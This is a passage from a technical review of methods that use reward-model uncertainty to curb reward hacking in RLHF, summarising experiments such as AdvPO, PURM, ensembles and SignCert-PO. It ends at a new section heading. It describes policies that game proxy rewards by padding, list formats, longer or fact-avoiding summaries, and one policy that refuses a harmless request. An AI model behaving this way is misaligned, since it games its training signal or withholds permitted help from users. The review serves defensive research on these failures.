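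When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the rating scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the variances became more alike, and the reduction in spread fell from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8. This fits the theory well, because if all answers had the same variance, the method would be an ordinary KL penalty with a different coefficient.

### A worst case for the whole policy

A per-answer penalty assumes the worst case for each answer separately. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that this is too pessimistic, because the reward model has only one set of weights, which can't be the worst case for every answer at once. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the single set of plausible last-layer weights that is worst for the policy as a whole.

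Let $e(x,y)$ be the hidden state from which the last layer computes the score, and let $g$ be the average hidden state of the policy's answers minus that of some reference answers, such as ones that annotators preferred. The plausible weights lie within a distance $b$ of the trained weights $\hat\phi$, measured with a matrix $M$ that records which hidden states the reward model's training data covered. The worst case has an exact solution, and the policy maximises

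$$\hat\phi^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

minus the usual KL penalty. In effect, each answer's score goes down by

$$\frac{b\; e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}}.$$

The reduction is large when an answer points in the direction the whole policy has drifted, if that direction was rare in the training data. An answer that points the other way gets a bonus.

Suppose one direction represents the use of tables, with $b = M = 1$. If half the policy's answers sit one unit above the reference answers and half sit one unit below, a per-answer penalty subtracts one point from each. AdvPO subtracts nothing on average, because no single mistake about tables could overrate both halves. If all the answers sit one unit above the reference answers, both methods subtract one point. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is never more pessimistic than the per-answer penalty, because the length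 of an average vector is at most the average length of the vectors.

This suits reward hacking that spreads across prompts as a shared style. It could miss exploits that differ between prompts, such as padding on one topic and extreme brevity on another, because these partly cancel in $g$.

Zhang and colleagues checked the uncertainty on answers that a policy produced during PPO, which few papers do. They trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model and compared the two models' scores during PPO. The uncertainty generally rose with the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries of Reddit posts. The gold score eventually fell under ordinary PPO but stayed high under AdvPO. They left out the KL penalty in these runs to make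 overoptimisation as severe as possible.

A second set of experiments used reward models trained on human preferences and a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table shows wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue, 200 prompts | Summaries, 100 prompts |
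|---|---|---|
| Per-answer penalty against PPO | 33.5% to 27.0% | 50% to 30% |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0% to 20.0% | 75% to 18% |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference answers | 35.5% to 25.0% | 55% to 39% |
| AdvPO against per-answer penalty | 36.0% to 24.5% | 67% to 30% |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% to 30.5% | 74% to 17% |

The reference answers explain much of AdvPO's lead on summaries. The per-answer penalty was tested without reference answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with the version of AdvPO that also lacked them, so the results don't isolate the benefit of a joint worst case. The best evidence for the uncertainty term is AdvPO's comparison with PPO that also used reference answers, but its result of 55 to 39 on 100 summaries could be chance.

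The radius $b$ also needs tuning, since the theory behind it assumes an infinitely wide network. Zhang and colleagues tried four values of $b^2$ between 1 and 15 and chose one that kept the uncertainty stable while the reward on validation prompts stayed high. They also found that subtracting from the reward acted like a lower learning rate, so they rescaled the rewards to compensate.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a similar penalty, but measures distance from the policy's answers before reinforcement learning instead of from the reward model's training data. This makes it similar to the KL penalty but more selective. However, an answer can be close to the policy's early answers and still be hard to score.

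### Penalising overlap between reward distributions

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) estimate uncertainty from comparisons in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM). Comparisons don't determine the scale of PURM's means and standard deviations, so a raw variance is hard to interpret.

Sun and colleagues therefore measure how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

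$$\text{BC} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\right).$$

The overlap between two answers' predicted reward distributions is 1 when the distributions are identical and close to 0 when they are almost entirely separate. It doesn't change if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same factor. The uncertainty $u$ of an answer is its average overlap with up to 10,000 earlier answers, and PPO maximises $\mu - \lambda u$.

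Overlap is a weak measure of uncertainty here because it shows how hard it is to tell which of two answers is better, rather than how far a score may be from the truth. A very high score overlaps with few others. In the four-answer group, the padded answer has a variance of 100 and the useful answer has a variance of 1, but each has an average overlap of 0.26 with the other three answers, so the penalty would treat them alike. If the padded answer's score rose from 20 to 40 with the same variance, its overlap and penalty would both shrink.

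Tests of the uncertainty estimate gave plausible results. As Sun and colleagues reversed more of the training preferences, average overlap rose until half were reversed. It then fell, since a consistently reversed preference is as easy to learn as the original. Overlap averaged 0.031 on familiar chat data and between 0.046 and 0.065 on five datasets covering mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese. Part of that increase may come from answers being similar in quality, since such answers overlap even if the reward model scores them all correctly.

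For the PPO experiment, Sun and colleagues split their preference data in half. They used one half to train the reward models for a 3-billion-parameter policy, and the other half to train a separate model that stood in for the true reward. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the true reward began to collapse after about 1,500 steps. With PURM and $\lambda = 10$, it peaked higher and began to collapse at around 3,000 steps. An ensemble of five models delayed the collapse only slightly. At the end of training, the policy trained with the ordinary model refused to explain how to get free clothes, while the one trained with PURM answered normally.

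The penalty seems to account for most of the gain, because PURM with $\lambda = 0$ did only slightly better than the ordinary model. With $\lambda = 100$, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy, which is an extreme case of a penalty discouraging new answers. The curves appear to come from single runs. The stand-in for the true reward learned from the same kind of data as the other models, so it may share some of their biases. Average overlap declined later in training, which Sun and colleagues interpret as a shift from exploration to exploitation, but it could equally mean that inflated scores had moved away from the earlier ones.

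### Using both

A weight and a penalty can be combined by penalising the score first and weighting the result. With the shrinkage weight $w = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ and baseline $b$, the advantage becomes

$$w\,(r - \lambda\sigma^2 - b) = w\,(r-b) - (1-w)\,\lambda\tau^2.$$

The right-hand side gives a reliable answer its ordinary advantage, and gives $-\lambda\tau^2$ to an answer whose score is meaningless, however large its variance. The developer can therefore label some unfamiliar answers, estimate how many points worse than average they tend to be, and set $\lambda\tau^2$ to that number.

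In the four-answer group, $\lambda = 0.5$ makes this shortfall about 2 points. With a baseline that weights the penalised scores by reliability, the useful answer gets +2.6, the next two get +0.6 and −1.8, and the padded one gets −1.3. The penalty alone gave the padded answer −26.1 and made the poor third answer look good. A developer who can estimate epistemic variance separately can use the total variance to set the weight and only the epistemic part in the penalty, so that disagreement about taste doesn't push the policy in any direction. No experiment in this section tests such a combination or compares a weight with a penalty based on the same variance.

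Combining the weight and the penalty doesn't protect against a bad variance estimate. If the reward model gave the padded answer a variance of 1, the weight would be 0.8 and the penalty half a point, and the policy would learn to pad. Overestimating the variance does more damage through a penalty alone than through a weight, because the penalty grows without limit and the weight can't fall below zero.

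| Situation | Suitable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| All answers to a prompt are about equally uncertain | Weight | The policy learns little from contested prompts |
| Some answers are unfamiliar, and labelled samples show that these are usually worse | Penalty, or both | Good new answers become rarer |
| Unfamiliar answers may be better, and labels are affordable | Weight, with uncertain answers sent for labelling | The policy can stay in a region that the reward model scores badly |
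| Contested prompts and unfamiliar answers both occur, with separate variance estimates | Both: total variance in the weight, epistemic variance in the penalty | Two settings to tune, and no published test |
| The whole policy is drifting towards one style | AdvPO with good reference answers | Exploits that differ between prompts can cancel out |
| A bad training run would cost more than a good one would gain | Variance-weighted KL penalty | Smaller average improvement, as in the 2024 experiment |
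| The variance ranks answers correctly but has the wrong scale | Threshold that drops a fixed share of answers | The policy learns nothing from the dropped answers |
| The variance doesn't track the error | Neither; ordinary KL penalty and more labels | Slower learning on all answers, including well-scored ones |

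## What training experiments have found

Several experiments have reduced reward hacking by using an estimate of reward uncertainty during training. Few of them show that the estimate was responsible, because averaging several reward models, sampling more answers or changing the policy less can also reduce it.

### The gold-reward test

Most experiments on language models use the method of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a fixed gold reward model replaces human annotators. In a typical example, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy to generate two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model to pick the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on these choices. They then optimised the policy against a proxy and scored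 its answers with the gold model.

Plotting both scores against training steps shows when the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score is still rising. Plotting them against the KL distance from the starting policy also accounts for how fast each method changes the policy. A method that only slowed training down would follow the same curve as ordinary training but stop earlier. For best-of-n sampling, the KL distance is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.6 for 4 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

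In this test, the gold model's preferences count as correct. If the gold model gives higher scores to padded answers, a policy that learns to pad will appear to improve. The gold model's preferences are also always consistent, whereas human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time. Coste and colleagues therefore flipped a quarter of the labels at random in some experiments.

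Random flips are a poor model of human disagreement, which is concentrated on certain questions. If the labels otherwise always favor the answer with the higher gold score, every comparison has the same 25% chance of a wrong label. A perfect estimate of aleatoric uncertainty would then be the same for all comparisons, so it could not distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones. The test therefore mostly measures the value of epistemic uncertainty.

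### Games and simulated robots

In a game, researchers know the true reward and can corrupt it deliberately. Suzuki and Ogata (2021), in *Stable deep reinforcement learning method by predicting uncertainty in rewards*, added random noise to the rewards of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pong. Their agent had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. They added a branch that predicts a variance and divided the critic's squared error by it, as in the Gaussian likelihood. The actor used features from the critic, but they did not weight its updates by the predicted variance.

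Suzuki and Ogata ran each game five times at noise variances of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The agent with the variance branch learned faster than the original agent in every setting and reached about the same top score. It learned faster even without added noise, which they attribute to uncertainty in the games' ordinary rewards. Another possible cause is that the extra branch improved the features the network learned.

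The added noise had the same variance throughout a run, so a perfect variance estimate would have been constant. Dividing by a constant changes the size of the critic's updates but cannot reduce the relative weight of unreliable rewards.

Singha used deliberately false rewards instead of adding noise. In a 10 × 10 grid world, three trap squares give 4 points and the goal gives 10, but a hidden true reward penalises the traps. The agent divides the estimated value of each action by $1 + \lambda U$, where $U$ combines disagreement among value estimates with disagreement among three simulated annotators. Over the last 100 episodes, it entered traps 274 times, 93.6% fewer than the standard agent's roughly 4,290.

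The design of the annotators explains part of this result. One gives stable ratings close to the truth, another rates the traps as moderately attractive, and the third gives the traps highly erratic ratings. Singha therefore built in disagreement where the reward is wrong, assuming the link between uncertainty and error instead of testing it. In an ablation, discounting based only on the value estimates still reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4, and adding the annotators reduced them to about 0.

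An agent can also avoid traps without completing the task. The agent's mean observed reward fell from 166 to 1.2, below the 10 given for reaching the goal. In a separate comparison, its true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the baseline. Singha reports that the gap between observed and true return shrank by 95.9%, to 3.2. However, the agent's average observed and true returns are given as 9.1 and −4.0, a gap of 13.1, which would make the reduction at most 83%.

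The formula also has a weakness. Dividing a negative value by a number above 1 moves it towards zero, so uncertainty makes a bad action look better.

Singha also tested the method on simulated walking robots. On one of them, Walker2d, Singha interprets a stable return of about 110 as good behaviour and the baselines' peaks of about 350 as exploitation of the simulator. Well-trained agents usually score in the thousands on this task, so a return of 350 could equally reflect better walking.

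### Penalising disagreement within an ensemble

Coste and colleagues trained five copies of each proxy reward model with different random seeds and compared the mean score, the minimum and the variance penalty.

In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single model by up to 30%, and by up to 75% when labels were flipped. With flipped labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

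With PPO, using the minimum reward across an ensemble or penalising the ensemble's variance reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss in gold score. With a single reward model, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the ensemble's variance during PPO. With flipped labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean therefore moved towards answers on which the reward models disagreed. Since the penalty also improved gold scores, the mean score was probably too high for many of those answers.

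Four reward models worked almost as well as five, and three worked somewhat less well. This is encouraging because variance estimates from so few scores are imprecise. Random errors in the estimates probably average out over thousands of updates, at least for a penalty proportional to the variance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less favourable results using human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models in each group were about equally accurate on held-out data. Yet in the two tasks with preference data, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

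Ensembles of reward models were more useful when their members were pretrained separately. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with such an ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models beat the starting policy in 90.0% of cases, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for the average single model.

These ensemble figures use the mean score and ignore the variance. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. More cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summarization task. This may explain why a variance penalty helped Coste and colleagues more, since their small proxy reward models and flipped labels probably caused many errors on which the ensemble members disagreed.

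Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the reward models used in training, and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking during reinforcement learning. A judge trained on the same preferences can share the reward models' errors and overstate the policy's progress.

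Some forms of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers used a list format. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers did, whether it trained on the whole ensemble or any of three individual members. On another task, summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, so it had fewer facts to get wrong.

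The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so a gate based on their disagreement would probably have reduced the updates very little. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move a policy so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Reweighting the policy gradient

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO (Sign-Certified Policy Optimization), uses a weight that shrinks or reverses the advantages whose signs flip most easily under small changes to the reward model's last layer. They trained policies on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The gold judge was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones.

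The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy's answer to a reference answer. The ensemble penalty uses three reward models. BSPO keeps the policy close to answers that its earlier version was reasonably likely to produce.

| Task and policy | Starting policy | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble penalty | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
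| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings. Its largest lead over Dr. GRPO, 39 points, was with the smallest policy, but most of that lead came from preventing a collapse late in training. Dr. GRPO reached 55.8% at its best point during training, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. A developer who could recognise that point and stop there would reduce the gap to about 6 points.

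In an ablation with the smallest policy, Ono and colleagues replaced the weight with one that depends only on the size of the advantage and ignores the reward model's hidden states. The policy reached 54.3%, keeping 33 points of the 39-point gain, so the uncertainty estimate contributed the other 6. Both versions suppress small advantages, whose signs are the easiest for errors to flip, and this doesn't require a variance estimate.

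The remaining 5.7 points suggest that the hidden states add useful information. With three runs per version, a standard test gives a $p$-value of about 0.04. The researchers also chose each method's settings by gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

The main setting is the share of answers that get a negative weight. For Pythia 1B, the best share was 40%, so the update treated that share of answers as if the reward model had scored them on the other side of the group mean. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, 10% worked best, and 40% reduced the win rate to 60.1%, below Dr. GRPO's 66.9%. Because some weights were negative, the results do not show how well weights between 0 and 1 would work.

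The gains also depended on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. When Ono and colleagues trained the Pythia 1B reward model on ten times as many comparisons, SignCert-PO led Dr. GRPO by 77.9% to 55.3% at its best setting. With twenty times as many, it trailed at every setting, and its best result was 56.1% against 64.1%. These were single runs, and Ono and colleagues report that the reward model had overfitted by then.

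SignCert-PO kept the policy where the reward model was more accurate. With the Pythia 1B policy and a share of 40%, the proxy and gold models agreed on 62.8% of comparisons between the policy's own answers, averaged over training. Under Dr. GRPO they agreed on 52.9%, barely more than chance. The agreement rate is more direct evidence than a win rate because it measures the reward model's accuracy on the answers used for training.

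The ranking of the methods does not seem to depend on the gold model. Ono and colleagues had the Pythia 1B policies judged again by Gemma 3, a language model unrelated to the gold and proxy models, and the ranking of all five training methods stayed the same. Gemma 3 preferred SignCert-PO's summaries to the references in 43.7% of cases, and it preferred Dr. GRPO's summaries to the references in 13.3%.

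The ensemble penalty did surprisingly badly. With Pythia 1B, it produced a policy worse than the starting one. Its three reward models had 410 million parameters each, to keep the total size comparable, but three 1-billion-parameter models did no better. This conflicts with the result of Coste and colleagues, who used a different training algorithm and usually five reward models, so it may reflect this set-up more than ensembles in general.

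SignCert-PO added no measurable training time. A step with Pythia 1B took 7.47 seconds, compared with 7.54 for Dr. GRPO and 10.93 for AdvPO. Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers, the remedy proposed by Ackermann and colleagues, raised Dr. GRPO to 57.6%, almost as high as SignCert-PO alone. Combining retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%.

### Dropping answers with middling scores

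A simpler approach is to estimate reliability from the score itself. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that very high and very low scores predicted whether a program was correct more consistently than middling scores did. Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfectly calibrated reward model, because the share of correct programs varies more from sample to sample when the chance of success is 50% than when it is 95%.

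Their method samples several answers to a prompt, ranks them by score and trains the policy on a selection. One version uses only the best and worst answers. Another draws the best answer half the time and a random other answer the rest of the time. The researchers trained a 6.7-billion-parameter policy to write code and judged its programs by running tests. They also trained a policy on all the sampled answers, which separates the effect of filtering from the effect of sampling more answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt.

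| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO on all sampled answers | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Best answer only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Best and random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Best and worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Sampling more answers accounts for roughly half of the improvement over ordinary PPO. Filtering with the "best and random" version raises the number of problems solved by about four of 164 in HumanEval and five of 160 in LeetCode Contest. Each figure is also the best of five training epochs, so chance could explain much of the difference. The paper's abstract gives larger gains of 7.9% and 10.0%, but these are relative improvements over two other methods, Magicoder and BOND.

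Training only on the best answers did worse than ordinary PPO. The policy apparently needs bad examples as well as good ones, so a gate that happened to remove most low-scoring answers could make training worse.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a softer rule, closer to a reliability weight. It selects answers with probability proportional to $|r|^k$, where the score $r$ ranges from −1 to 1, so answers scoring near zero are rarely selected. With $k=3$, the policy solved 81.9% of HumanEval problems and 76.5% of MBPP problems, about as many as with the rules that drop answers.

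Results on two mathematics benchmarks give mixed evidence that filtering helps by removing unreliable reward scores. On Ape210K, a set of school-level problems, the "best and random" filter raised accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2% with a learned reward model, and from 82.1% to 83.8% with an exact reward, which compares the final answer with the correct one. The exact reward has almost no unreliable scores to remove, so most of the gain on this benchmark probably has another cause. Sampling more answers is a likely one, because the baseline was ordinary PPO. On CMATH, a similar benchmark, the gain was 2.8 points with the learned reward model and only 0.4 with the exact reward, which fits the reliability explanation better.

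To choose a filter before training, Zhang and colleagues measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in correctness that the scores explain. On the starting policy's answers, $R^2$ was 0.886 without a filter and 0.952 when only the best and worst answers were kept. This comparison favours filters that keep extreme scores, because a wider range of scores would raise $R^2$ even if every score were equally accurate.

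### Separating the variance from a smaller step

Weights below 1 tend to slow training, and slower training delays reward hacking even if the weights contain no information about which scores are reliable. Shuffling the weights among the answers in each batch would control for this directly, because the average weight would stay the same but each answer's weight would no longer depend on how reliable its score was. None of the studies in the table below appears to have used this control.

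Eisenstein and colleagues compared an ensemble's mean reward with and without a penalty for disagreement, and found little benefit from the penalty. Training speed is unlikely to explain their results, because they trained policies roughly to convergence at several KL coefficients. Coste and colleagues made a similar comparison, plotted the results against KL distance, and found a clear benefit, particularly with flipped labels. The ablation by Ono and colleagues isolates the contribution of the hidden states but does not match the size of the updates.

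Among the studies covered earlier, Banerjee and colleagues provide the most relevant check. The benefit of their variance-weighted constraint shrank when the variances became more alike. The PPO experiments with URM, PURM and AdvPO all support using uncertainty, but none included a shuffled control. No policy training with UARM has been published.

SEED-GRPO (2025) and GCPO (2026) shrink updates according to the policy's own uncertainty, so they are only indirect evidence about weighting by reward-model variance. If an answer key provides the reward, there is almost no scoring error to filter out, so a gain would show that smaller steps on difficult prompts can help by themselves. This possibility makes a shuffled control more important in studies of reward-model variance.

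| Study | Source of uncertainty | How the study used it | Policy | Judge | Main gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and Ogata | Variance predicted by an extra branch | Divides the critic's error | Small network for Atari games | Game score | Faster learning, about the same top score | One extra branch |
| Coste and colleagues | Disagreement among five reward models | Variance penalty or minimum score | 1.4 billion parameters | 7-billion-parameter gold model | Up to 75% higher gold score in best-of-n sampling with flipped labels | Training and running five reward models |
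| Eisenstein and colleagues | Disagreement among five reward models | Mean, median, minimum, or mean minus standard deviation | 770 million parameters for summaries | Larger reward model and PaLM 2 | 90.0% wins against 85.3% for a single model, using the mean | Five separate pretraining runs |
| Ono and colleagues | Sensitivity of the advantage's sign to the last layer | Weight on the advantage, sometimes negative | 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | Skywork 8B or GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.0% wins against 21.0% at the end of training, and 62.1% against 55.8% at the best point | Almost no extra time, but one setting to tune |
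| Zhang and colleagues, policy filtration | Rank or size of the score | Drops or down-weights middling scores | 6.7 billion parameters for code | Program tests | 82.9% on HumanEval against 80.2% without filtering | Sampling several answers per prompt |
| Singha | Disagreement among value estimates and simulated annotators | Divides the value of an action | Grid-world agent | Known true reward | 93.6% fewer trap visits | Several value estimates and annotators, and a much lower observed reward |

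## Watching for failure during training

A gate can pass every test before training and still fail later, because the policy keeps changing and the gate influences which answers the policy learns to write. Five failures are worth watching for, and each produces a different pattern in the training logs.

### Confident errors

The most dangerous answers have a high reward score, a large error in that score and a low predicted variance. The variance weighting leaves their updates at nearly full strength, so training makes them more common.

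Good calibration on average does not prevent this. Suppose 1,000 equally good answers all have a predicted variance of 0.26. For 990 of them, the reward model's scoring errors average zero and have a variance of 0.1. It overrates the other ten by 4 points. The average squared error is 0.26, so the group passes a calibration test. With a signal variance of 1, every answer gets a weight of 0.79, and the ten overrated answers gain about 3.2 points of weighted advantage. If training multiplies an answer's odds by $e$ raised to its weighted advantage, the overrated answers' share grows from 1% to about 19%. The average squared error is then about 3.1, twelve times the predicted variance, though no individual prediction has changed.

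Now suppose the reward model also overrates some answers by 4 points but gives them a variance of 16. Their weight is 0.06, so their odds rise by only about a quarter. Without a gate, both kinds of error would spread equally fast, but the gate slows only those with high predicted variance.

Noisy variance estimates add to the problem. For an ensemble of five with roughly normal scores, about 9% of answers get an estimated variance below a quarter of the true variance by chance. The policy can learn to favour answers on which the ensemble members happen to agree.

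Statisticians call a simpler version of this effect the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that when a decision is chosen because it has the best estimated value, that estimate is too optimistic on average. In *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) study a choice between boxes whose hidden rewards have noisy estimates. When the noise differs between boxes, rules that account for each box's noise level do better than picking the highest estimate. But these rules assume the noise level is known exactly, and a reward model's predicted variance is only an estimate of it.

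In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no policy could beat random assignment. The usual method of evaluating a policy with a model's predictions still showed employment gains of around 60%. The paper also proves that large false gains are possible even if the model is accurate, stable and calibrated on past data, and even if a second model trained on separate data is used to evaluate the policy. One cause is regularisation, which pulls predictions towards zero where data is scarce. This bias is small on past decisions but can be large on those the optimiser picks. A second reward model trained on the other half of a preference dataset is therefore a weak check on the first.

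Searching over more answers makes the problem worse. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) bound how far an ensemble overrates the best-scoring of $K$ answers. Ignoring any offset shared by all answers to a prompt, the bound is $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ bounds the variance of the error in the mean score. If $v = 1$, the bound rises from 2.4 points for 16 answers to 3.7 for 1,000. They also prove that detecting an error shared by all the ensemble's members requires information beyond their scores.

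Freshly labeling the answers with the largest positive weighted advantages is the clearest way to detect confident errors. If the reward model overrates these answers by much more than it overrates a random sample, the policy is probably exploiting it. Distance from normal answers can give a warning without new labels. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports that hacked answers consistently had larger Mahalanobis distances, which measure how far a hidden state lies from a reference group relative to that group's spread. The paper's reward model had a specially trained hidden state, so the result may not hold for other reward models.

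Making the gate steeper does little against confident errors, because their predicted variance is low. A better response is to return to an earlier version of the policy, add labelled examples of the exploit to the reward model's training data, and raise the KL penalty until the new reward model is ready.

### Lost signal

If most weights are near zero, the policy learns little. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse a related problem, reward models that give nearly the same score to all of a policy's likely answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

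$$\Big(\text{average variance of the scores across a prompt's answers}\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

This variance is the spread of scores across answers, not the predicted error of one score. A constant weight of 0.1 divides every difference between scores by 10 and the variance of the scores by 100, so the lower bound grows 4.6-fold. Under plain gradient ascent without a KL penalty, training would actually take ten times as long, because every step is a tenth of the size.

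In one experiment, Razin and colleagues compressed the scores of a ground-truth reward model without changing their order. The compressed model still ranked every pair of answers correctly, but the variance of its scores was only 0.11. A learned reward model with a variance of 0.63 ranked just 66% of the starting policy's answer pairs correctly, yet it raised the true reward considerably faster during the six epochs of training. Across the reward models they tested, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, and combining variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. Over longer runs, training with the less accurate models risks reward hacking, so high variance is useful only if enough of it reflects real differences in quality.

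GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which partly compensates for a small spread. For rewards of 0 or 1, each question still counts in proportion to that standard deviation, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) derives. A question that the policy answers correctly 99% of the time therefore counts a fifth as much as one it answers correctly half the time. An additional reliability weight of 0.2 would reduce that to a twenty-fifth.

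A useful number to track is the effective sample size of a group of answers:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size of the weights equals the number of answers if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single answer dominates. Scaling all the weights by the same factor does not change it, so the mean weight has to be logged as well.

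| Weights of four answers | Mean weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.16 | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.1 |

The first row is the group with the padded answer, where the gate works as intended. In the second row, the policy learns almost nothing from the prompt. The last row has a less obvious problem. Only one score is reliable, so there is no other reliable score to compare it with. If that score is 8 and the others average 4, the reliability-weighted mean is 7.8, and the good answer's weighted advantage is only about 0.2.

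The mean weight can also fall correctly, because the scores have become less reliable, so the first step is to check the predicted variances against fresh labels. If the variances are too high by a constant factor, rescaling them restores the signal. If they are accurate, training needs more reliable scores, or more answers per prompt so that more groups contain at least two reliably scored answers.

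*ReDit* (2025) instead speeds up training by adding random noise to rewards that take only a few values, which widens their spread. This is a poor remedy for a closed gate, because the noise carries no information about which answers are better.

### Uneven coverage

A high average weight can hide a group of prompts from which the policy is learning little. Suppose 2% of the prompts are in Swahili, with an average weight of 0.1, and the rest have an average weight of 0.8. The overall mean is still 0.79, but the Swahili prompts get only 0.25% of the total weight. The policy's Swahili answers will then change mainly as a side effect of training on other languages.

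The same problem can affect contested questions and unusual safety cases. In the safety cases, a confident helpfulness score can also outweigh an uncertain warning.

Uncertainty tends to cluster by subject. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* tests sending the most uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge against sending the same number at random. On RM-Bench, a test built to expose biases in reward models, choosing by uncertainty beat random choice by 8.4 percentage points on code and 6.7 on mathematics, but only 1.1 on safety. This suggests that the reward model was uncertain mostly about code and mathematics, so a gate based on the same uncertainty would have slowed learning most on those subjects.

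Theory about cautious policies supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues bound the loss from choosing the answer with the highest pessimistic estimate, and the bound depends on how well the preference data covers the best answers. If that data contains nothing like the best Swahili answers, the guarantee is weak for Swahili, no matter how many English comparisons the data includes.

To detect the problem, a developer can divide each topic's share of the total weight by its share of the prompts. In the Swahili example this ratio is about 0.13. If a topic has a low ratio and the policy improves little on a separate test of it, the policy is missing useful training on that topic.

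The remedy depends on the source of the uncertainty. More labels can raise the weights on Swahili but not on a contested question. There, the developer has to decide what the policy should do, for example by writing a guideline and scoring answers against it. Scaling up all of a topic's weights also restores its influence, but the policy then learns from the bad scores that the gate was meant to suppress.

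### Stale calibration

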